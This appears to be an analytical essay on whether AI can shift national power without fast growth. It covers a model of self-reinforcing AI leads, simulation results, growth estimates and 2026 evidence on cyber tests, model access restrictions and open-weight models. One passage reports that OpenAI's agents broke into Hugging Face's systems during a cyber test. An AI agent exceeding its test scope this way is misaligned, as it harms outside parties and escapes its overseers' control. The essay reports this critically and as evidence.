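Sytsma runs the model with two speeds of investment. If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. If it adjusts slowly, the income gap opens later, but slow investment cannot stabilise a lead in technology and deployment that is already self-reinforcing.

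### When a lead grows by itself

If λx is positive, the lead always grows in this model, because better AI then speeds up AI progress. If λx is negative, a lead can still grow in two ways.

In the first, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel, better AI leads to more use and more use leads to better AI. The lead grows if this loop is stronger than the forces that erode it:

βρ > λx × λz

This applies only while the leader has enough hardware. Once hardware runs short, a different loop takes over, in which higher income pays for hardware, hardware allows more use, use improves the technology, and better technology raises income. The lead then grows if

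βμ > λx × (λh + μ)

Sytsma illustrates the model with four examples. The table checks each of them against both conditions.

| Example | βρ | λx × λz | βμ | λx × (λh + μ) | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Grows |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0.015 | Grows if hardware is plentiful, fades if it is short |
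| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.015 | 0.005 | Grows |

In the scaling wall scenario, AI stops improving much and rivals copy what exists, so the lead disappears. The flywheel scenario passes both tests easily, even though rivals copy the technology fast enough to halve a lead in three and a half years.

The stable gap is the most interesting example for the question of power without growth. It passes the first test but fails the second. In Sytsma's simulation, the leader soon runs short of hardware, and the gap then halves only about every 32 years. By Sytsma's definition this isn't a decisive advantage, because the lead is fading. But the trailing country would still be behind for a generation, and the example doesn't require either economy to grow quickly.

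### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above. He ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of investment. Each run simulated twenty years.

| Head start and investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than a hundredfold | Hundredfold gap within 20 years |
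|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 23.6 percent | 37.6 percent | 38.8 percent |
| 3 months, fast | 20.4 percent | 33.8 percent | 45.8 percent |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2 percent | 21.4 percent | 58.4 percent |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6 percent | 16.4 percent | 62.0 percent |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly changes the share of leads that fade. That share stays between 20 and 24 percent in all eight combinations because it depends on the feedback parameters.

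Sytsma chose a hundredfold gap as a convenient sign of an extreme outcome. At that gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income each year.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx and so included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware and only 2 through the flywheel. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap because a leader that deploys more and more AI soon runs short of hardware. In an online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to reach a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

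### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the draws were positive. The lead grows whenever λx is positive, whatever the other parameters are. The choice of range alone therefore produced divergence in most of the simulations.

Readers can roughly undo this choice using the published counts. Of the about 2,500 runs that would have had a positive λx, 78 percent reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 to 6 percent of the about 1,500 that would have had a negative one. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10 percent chance but accepted the rest of the model should expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent across all of Sytsma's runs.

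The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma derived it from estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months and that automated research could make this progress about four times as fast. He then assumed that half of the progress would matter to the wider economy and that rivals would fail to copy a quarter of the speed-up. Under these assumptions, the leader's technology would pull ahead by about 70 percent a year (0.53 in logs).

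That rate is constant, but λx multiplies the existing lead, so the two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At a tenfold lead, a λx of 0.50 makes the gap widen by 1.15 a year, more than twice as fast as the estimate from which λx was derived. The calculation supports a large head start for as long as only the leader has automated research, but it does not show that a lead would keep accelerating on its own.

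Even the fastest decay in Sytsma's range, which halves a lead in 2.3 years, may be too slow. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. That is a drop of more than four fifths in about thirteen months. User votes are a crude measure of technology, and these figures are now old. Sytsma responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that a country can match its rival's models and still fall behind in using them and in building data centres.

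That reply depends on β, the amount that AI improves through use, which nobody has measured. With the other parameters in the middle of their ranges and λx at −0.15, the hardware loop makes a lead grow only if β is above about 0.53. At that value, a leader using twice as much AI as its rival would improve its technology more than 40 percent a year faster, before accounting for any copying. AI companies do learn from their users, but an effect that large would be extraordinary.

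### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do about a growing lead. He took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the point where the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, and changed the parameters to represent one of two policies. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, procurement rules and similar measures.

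| Strength of the policy | Denial, with an explosion | Denial, without one | Containment, with an explosion | Containment, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0 percent | 30.1 percent | 0.3 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Medium | 6.2 percent | 67.5 percent | 0.6 percent | 14.5 percent |
| Strong | 11.5 percent | 92.8 percent | 0.8 percent | 19.3 percent |

The figures are the share of runs in which the policy kept the gap below a hundredfold at year 20. In runs where strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one.

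Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is very hard to stop once a large gap exists, but this result depends heavily on how strong he made the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. Since positive values of λx run up to 0.50, this turns only about 12 percent of them negative, close to the 11.5 percent of runs in which the policy worked. The weak and medium versions would turn 4 and 8 percent negative, and they worked in 3.0 and 6.2 percent of runs. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 might have looked very effective, though it is hard to say what such a policy would be. The success rate of 92.8 percent without an explosion is based on only about 80 runs.

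It is also unclear how a follower could carry out full-stack denial. Its main real-world counterpart is the set of controls on advanced chips that the United States, the leader in AI, imposes on China. A follower would need to control something the leader cannot easily replace. China has some leverage of this kind through the rare earth metals it refines, but it does not make the leader's most advanced chips.

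Strong denial works better when it starts earlier. Applied at a smaller gap, it prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes that involved an explosion. Sytsma therefore suggests that governments prepare to respond quickly, before they can be certain that a lead will last. But they would then sometimes act against leads that would have faded anyway, as about a fifth of the leads in his simulations did.

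His colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about that kind of reaction in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*. They warn that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would seriously endanger American security. They would rather make the AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it.

### Can the lead grow while output grows slowly?

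Sytsma's model contains no growth rate for either bloc, only the gap between them. It therefore cannot show that AI would bring high growth, and its equations allow one slow-growing economy to keep a lasting lead over another.

To open a hundredfold gap in twenty years from a position of equality, the leader has to grow about 26 percent a year faster than the follower. If the follower grew at 2 percent, the leader would have to grow at about 28 percent, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth. If the leader grew at only 2 percent, the follower's income would have to fall by 19 percent a year, leaving about 1.5 percent of it after twenty years. The runs that take 14.5 years require an even larger difference, about 37 percent a year. So the 82 runs that reached a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion still involve explosive growth in the leading bloc, unless the follower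 collapses.

The smaller leads are more relevant. Sytsma reports that when a lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average 1.3 times as rich as the follower after twenty years. That requires growth rates to differ by only about 1.3 percentage points a year, which is quite possible between two countries with ordinary growth.

But this average does not fit another figure in his report. He says that lowering the threshold from a hundredfold to fiftyfold would add about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it. Those runs alone would raise the group's average to at least 2.7. The 1.3 may be a gap in logs, like the others in the model. If so, the leader would be about 3.7 times as rich and would have grown nearly 7 percentage points a year faster, so these runs would need much faster growth than the report suggests.

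The gap in the model changes in proportion to its size, so even a slow divergence eventually becomes fast. Suppose λx is −0.15, β is at its maximum of 1, and the responses of income and hardware are in the middle of Sytsma's ranges. For a leader that starts about 10 percent richer, the gap in logs then grows by about 6 percent a year.

| Year | Leader's income divided by the follower's | How much faster the leader is growing |
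|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.6 percent a year |
| 20 | 1.4 | 2 percent a year |
| 40 | 3.0 | 7 percent a year |
| 60 | 39 | 25 percent a year |

In the model, the leader could hold a decisive economic advantage, by Sytsma's definition, for about the first twenty years while both economies grow at normal rates. By year 40, either the leader would need to grow as fast as China did in its fastest decades or the follower would have to stagnate.

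The lead could last longer if followers found it easier to catch up as they fell further behind, because they would have more to copy. Sytsma mentions this as a natural extension of the model and expects it to turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. Two economies could then grow at the same modest rate while one stayed permanently richer. Catching up from far behind seems possible. At market exchange rates, American output per person was more than sixty times China's in 1980 and is now about six times.

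Sytsma's model also compares income per person, although total output matters more for power between countries as different in size as China and the United States. Its blocs have no populations, alliances or armies. A lead of 1.4 to 1 in income per person might have little effect on the balance of power, and the model cannot show how large a lead would make a follower start to concede.

### What if AI cannot replace everyone?

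Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work that people do, so AI labour adds directly to human labour. Standard models predict explosive growth under this assumption, which makes modest growth harder to believe. If growth were slow, some work would more likely still need people.

Sytsma relaxes the assumption in an appendix by limiting how easily AI can substitute for human labour. Extra AI then adds less to output while production still depends on people. He concludes that this limit changes the timing and size of a lead but does not necessarily prevent one, and that the limit disappears as AI becomes widespread.

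This last point holds only if the elasticity is above 1. In an economy that already has ten times as much AI labour as human labour, adjusted for productivity, one percent more AI labour raises effective labour by about 0.76 percent if the elasticity is 2, but by less than 0.005 percent if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for substitution between tasks, which is slightly different from substitution between AI and human labour, but it is a reasonable guide if people remain essential to some tasks.

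In that case, deploying more AI soon stops widening the income gap. If the follower had as much AI labour as human labour, deployment would put a leader with unlimited AI labour only about 35 percent ahead. The hardware loop would weaken too, since the extra income that pays for hardware would run out. A technology lead could still grow, because Sytsma's technology variable raises the output of people as well as machines. But better AI would have to keep making the remaining human work more productive, and the weak-link argument gives reasons to doubt that it would.

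### What AI agents might add to growth

Sytsma's earlier paper, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), estimated growth in two versions of an advanced economy like the American one between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", it can replace workers and researchers, and people can make more AI workers by buying more computing power. Sytsma assumed that the agents would be safe and that the economy would adopt them smoothly.

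| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Tool World | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Agent World | 5.8 percent | 4.6 percent |

Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World on average, and the median difference was 2.6 points. But in about 2 percent of the 1,000 simulations, Tool World grew slightly faster because the agents were inefficient and had too little computing power. The gains were largest when agents made up more than 90 percent of researchers and small when they made up between 10 and 50 percent.

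The report gives different figures for the size of Agent World's economy in 2045, putting it at three, 3.6 or nearly four times that of Tool World. Annual growth of 5.8 percent against 2.0 percent would make it only about 2.1 times as large after twenty years, and the median growth rates would make it about 1.65 times as large. The report's figures are higher because they average the final ratios, which a few extreme runs dominate. A single run in which Agent World ended a thousand times as large would raise the average ratio across 1,000 runs by about one. In a typical run, Agent World's economy ends about 65 percent larger, which would still be a very large gain.

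In this model, AI that can replace workers usually does not cause explosive growth within twenty years, even though computing power gets 15 percent cheaper every year. How much faster Agent World grew depended mostly on investment in computing power and on how many agents each unit of it could run. Still, median growth of 4.6 percent a year for two decades would count as sustained high growth, because it is well above the usual rate in rich countries.

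Sytsma compared two possible futures for one economy, so applying his figures to two rivals assumes that one adopts agents while the other uses only tools for twenty years. The United States would not necessarily be the one with agents. In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a separate simulation of the two countries, the United States keeps a stable lead in output when AI works alongside people, but China could narrow the gap, and under some conditions overtake, by increasing the number and quality of its AI agents. Sytsma similarly writes in the summary of his 2026 report that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage without the best models.

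## Cyber capability, restricted access and economic data in 2026

Sytsma had to guess how fast rivals copy a leader's advances in AI and how much the leader gains from using them. The events of 2026 give some evidence on copying. AI became much better at breaking into computer networks that year, and the American government began to control who could use the best models. The American economy grew about 2 percent in the latest full year of data. It is hard to find a state that got its way on anything because of AI, even though stronger AI alongside 2 percent growth looks like power without growth.

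### What the cyber tests found

The best public measurements of AI cyber capability come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, often before companies release them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April test on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it could successfully attack a well-defended system.

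AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long each task takes an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The measure is nearing its limit, however, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

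AISI therefore spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models broke into the network the first time AISI used it.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
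| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Small and weakly defended | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Network with industrial equipment | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardened | Every completed run |

Press reports said that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to complete AISI's hardened cyber range. That must have been a quick run, because Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At these prices even a poor government could pay for an attack, so money would not keep cyber capability in a few hands, though control over the models might.

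AISI listed many reasons for caution, including that it had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and some standard protections were missing. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that a deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

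OpenAI had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra by September. Its safety rules define "Critical" cyber capability as the ability to attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level, seven months after the company first released a model it treated as "High", the level below. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers, planning to give defenders wider access later. This was the company's own assessment, but AISI's tests in December support it.

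The same announcement refers to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test. This is better evidence than any simulation that such skills work in the real world. But no government ordered the attack, and none is publicly known to have gained anything from it.

Separate AI-assisted attacks had also recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The Turkish report *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*, from Mynet, identifies the British department as the one that pays pensions and benefits, and says that some of its online systems were still down on the fifth day. The British government had not named an attacker.

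No attacker is known to have demanded anything from Britain, so nobody is known to have gained power over it in Dahl's sense. The attacks did affect policy, but the government was reacting to a shared danger, not conceding to a rival. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

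### Who got access

Anton Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay about countries that build no leading AI of their own, describes how the United States began to restrict access to its best models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, its first list of approved users included no foreign firms or governments. Anthropic then told Washington it planned to widen access, and Washington intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. OpenAI soon limited the release of its own cyber model. According to Leicht, a later executive order gave the government exclusive access to leading models for up to 30 days before their public release.

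Others describe the order as much weaker. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called it "light-touch" in a June article listed in CSIS's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told the podcast Faster, Please! in August that the government's framework for vetting models was officially voluntary, but he questioned how voluntary it really was because nobody had published it. Leicht's account of the April restrictions also needs qualifying. AISI, a British government body, was testing Mythos Preview that month, so Britain could study the model even if its banks could not use it.

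The administration later went further, using its export control powers in a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity. Leicht writes that this cut off the rest of the world from Claude Fable 5, then the leading model. A government can withdraw access to an online model overnight, which it cannot do with chips already sold. Other states learned that their access could disappear, but the pressure was aimed at Anthropic. The episode is therefore good evidence that Washington has power over American AI companies, but only indirect evidence that AI gives it power over other states.

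Chip policy, by contrast, loosened. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences, case by case, for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese customers, which earlier rules had barred. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it was well ahead of anything Nvidia had recently been allowed to sell in China, and President Trump wanted the government to take a quarter of the revenue. This is the trade-off in Davidson's argument, in which the leader gives up some control over diffusion in exchange for income.

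China responded to Mythos by organising its own defences. Fedasiuk thinks the model's announcement sent a "tremor" through the Chinese security services. He says the Chinese model GLM-5.3 later became the basis of an arrangement for the country's cyber defenders to share capabilities, much like the American one. The American advance had therefore changed China's behaviour, but the change made China harder to coerce.

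Trump and Xi made little progress on AI, cyber operations or export controls at their May summit, according to CSIS. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the United States called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government is known to have given up anything, so the agreement is weak evidence of which country AI has made stronger.

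### Output, adoption and investment

US GDP grew by about 2 percent in 2025, the latest full year for which data are available. Output per hour worked in American business grew by between 2 and 3 percent, compared with an average of about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. The faster productivity growth may be an early effect of AI, but it may also be an ordinary fluctuation. Productivity grew as fast for several years around 2000, and then its growth slowed.

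AI has produced many large gains on particular tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarises two of the best-known studies. In an experiment with 453 professionals, access to ChatGPT cut the time spent on writing tasks by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. Among 5,172 customer-support workers at one firm, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent, and the least experienced workers gained most. Neither study was designed to measure effects on a whole economy.

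Software, where AI has improved fastest, shows that large gains on a task can lead to much smaller gains in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but software releases by only about 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it.

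These numbers roughly match the weak-link formula's predictions. If coding is a third of the work behind a release and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, then 2.8 times as much code produces 27 percent more releases. With an elasticity of 0.3, coding would have to be about half the work for releases to rise 30 percent. Nobody measured coding's share for this purpose, so the match is only a rough check on the model. Even a 30 percent rise in releases could overstate the economic gain, because a release that nobody downloads adds little value.

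Most firms are behind the software industry in using AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to about 22 percent in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. That would be much faster than the spread of electric motors through American factories, but the survey records only whether a firm uses AI at all.

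The labour market looks mixed too. CSIS reports remarkable stability in the occupations most exposed to AI, but also more than 115,000 layoffs in the technology industry by May. It says that AI "percolates" through the economy rather than arriving all at once.

AI has affected GDP more clearly through investment than through productivity. Companies' purchases of data centres, chips and software count as investment whether or not they raise productivity. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. He did not think the economy would have stood still without them, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other spending higher. The figure also does not subtract imports. Many of the chips come from Taiwan, and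 American GDP counts only what the United States produces.

An investment boom adds to growth only while investment is rising. Suppose AI investment starts at 2 percent of GDP and companies buy everything at home. To add one percentage point to growth every year, investment has to rise by about 1 percent of GDP every year, reaching around 12 percent after a decade. That is about two thirds of all current investment by American businesses and households. So the boom cannot lead to sustained high growth unless the data centres eventually make the rest of the economy more productive.

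### Leicht's argument about dependence

Even if few states have gained power by attacking others with AI, some might still gain it by supplying AI that others need. Leicht argues that this is the main danger for the 193 countries that have no leading AI developer. American companies have three reasons to favour customers at home: rivals copy their models by training on the models' answers, criminals misuse the models, and there may not be enough computing power for everybody. Countries that lose access would still face the cheaper competitors and better-equipped criminals that AI creates elsewhere.

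He expects many governments to respond by protecting their own AI industries. Firms forced to use worse AI would then become less competitive and need protection too. Such a country might keep growing at a normal modern pace, and its people might live comfortably. But its exports would buy a shrinking share of world output, and eventually it would be too weak to resist stronger countries' demands.

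This version of the argument depends on high growth in the countries at the centre, and Leicht explicitly assumes a radical economic transformation. If American growth rose only to 2.5 percent, as Cowen expects, a country growing at 2 percent would fall behind very slowly, and the income from selling Milanese suits would buy nearly as much in 2040 as it does now.

A dependent country can be vulnerable without any such gap in growth. A bank does not get richer because its payment system works, but it cannot operate without one. The vulnerability depends on how much a customer would lose by switching to the next best supplier. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares this dependence to that of a country that buys its fighter aircraft abroad, which may have a fine air force and still rely on a foreign partner for the next generation of aircraft. It proposes measuring AI sovereignty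 partly by the share of a country's AI computing power that the country itself controls. The comparison is helpful, but the paper's model assumes that AI will become an instrument of national power, so it is not evidence that AI has become one.

Marciniak similarly argues that control over parts of the supply chain, such as chips, chip-making equipment, cloud services or energy, may give a state or a company power that does not come from military strength. Several countries hold this kind of power. The United States has the models, but the Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has the chip factories and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory. Leicht advises countries to keep such positions, or to offer American companies sites and electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access.

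To estimate roughly when losing access to the best AI would be expensive for an economy, suppose a country has to switch to a substitute that stays a fixed number of months behind. The table gives the country's loss of output, assuming it would otherwise grow at 2 percent plus whatever AI adds.

| Growth added by AI | Substitute 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 2 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
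| 0.5 points a year | 0.2 percent | 0.3 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 2 points a year | 0.6 percent | 1.1 percent | 3.8 percent |
| 10 points a year | 3.1 percent | 5.3 percent | 17 percent |

If AI adds only modestly to growth and a good substitute is available, losing access would cost a country less than an ordinary trade dispute. Abruptly changing suppliers could cost more than the table shows, but only for a while. Economic dependence therefore gives a supplier much leverage only if AI adds a great deal to growth or the best substitute is years behind.

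Security is different because, as Leicht points out, there may be no level of AI that is good enough in cyber defence and financial trading, where the standard depends on the opponent's AI. A government could then badly need the best model even if it added nothing to GDP, but only against an opponent who has that model. Criminals who cannot get Astra's full abilities will attack with something weaker, and a country that also lacks Astra can defend itself with something equally weak. Losing access would be most dangerous if the supplier were the attacker or if a hostile state had stolen the model.

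### The reply from open-weight models

A company cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If such models stay close to the best closed ones, a government cannot gain much by restricting access to the closed models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month estimate comes from narrow tasks and the 7-month estimate from simulated networks, which test sustained attacks but are fewer.

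The lag on narrow tasks is only twice the head start that Leicht says a few American firms had gained by late May. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) takes AISI's result to mean that the balance between attackers and defenders is about to change. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. Open models are also often cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long network test cost about $85 with Anthropic's earlier Opus models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

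A later Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, did better still. In joint British and American tests in July, it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, according to CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre. On average K3 reached step 17 of 32. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 in the same simulation, which suggests a lag of about five months.

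But the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps by then. They also achieved the most serious result on about half the tasks in a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while K3 achieved it on none. AISI had warned that the lag it measured did not show whether open models would match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Zero Energy is harder still. A lag of a few months therefore reasonably describes the open models of mid-2026, but it is a weaker guide to how long Astra's abilities will stay rare.

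Leicht expects open models to fall further behind because training is getting more expensive and, he thinks, Chinese companies are abandoning open release. Moonshot's release of K3's weights, which TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms, counts against the second point, but he may still be right about cost. Fedasiuk similarly argues that although capable models are spreading and getting cheaper to run, using them for large-scale disruption still takes enormous computing power. With open weights, a country would no longer need American permission to use a model, but it would still need chips.

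They could also create a dependence on China. GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi all come from Chinese companies. A country that had built its defences on them would keep the versions it had downloaded, but it would rely on Chinese firms to keep publishing new ones.

### Power without growth, or something else?

Events in 2026 fit a weak version of the claim, that AI can become more useful in conflict without GDP rising much at the same time. AI's ability to attack networks grew very fast while AI had little visible effect on the wider economy, and Washington treated the best models as strategic assets. But AI would have decided power only if some state had got its way because of it, and the public record has no clear example of this.

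Slow adoption explains the economic data at least as well. If productivity growth speeds up in the early 2030s, the low growth of 2025 and 2026 will look like the delay between the introduction of electricity and its productivity gains. Kokotajlo's sequence, in which power shifts first and output rises soon afterwards, would also produce a year much like 2026. Two years of data are not enough to distinguish these possibilities from decades of modest growth.

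The restrictions may have held growth down a little, because OpenAI delayed Astra, the US government slowed the spread of Mythos, and businesses that would have paid for these abilities could not buy them. This is a mild form of the hoarding that Kokotajlo described in 2020. But the delays lasted weeks or months, and companies still sold versions of their models with the riskiest abilities blocked, so hoarding cannot explain much of the gap between what AI can do and what the economy has gained from it.

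The political half also has a simple alternative explanation, which is that skill at breaking into networks has not yet changed any state's position. China responded to one American model with its own defences, and Britain's cyber agency recommends several measures that require no AI, such as keeping tested backups.

Secrecy makes this hard to judge. Leicht cites early media reports that the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying service, may already have used Mythos for attacks while its adversaries had nothing equivalent. If so, the United States may have learned things that will help it in a negotiation or a war, and outsiders would not know. This advantage could matter a great deal without adding to GDP, but it could also have expired by the time China had a similar model.
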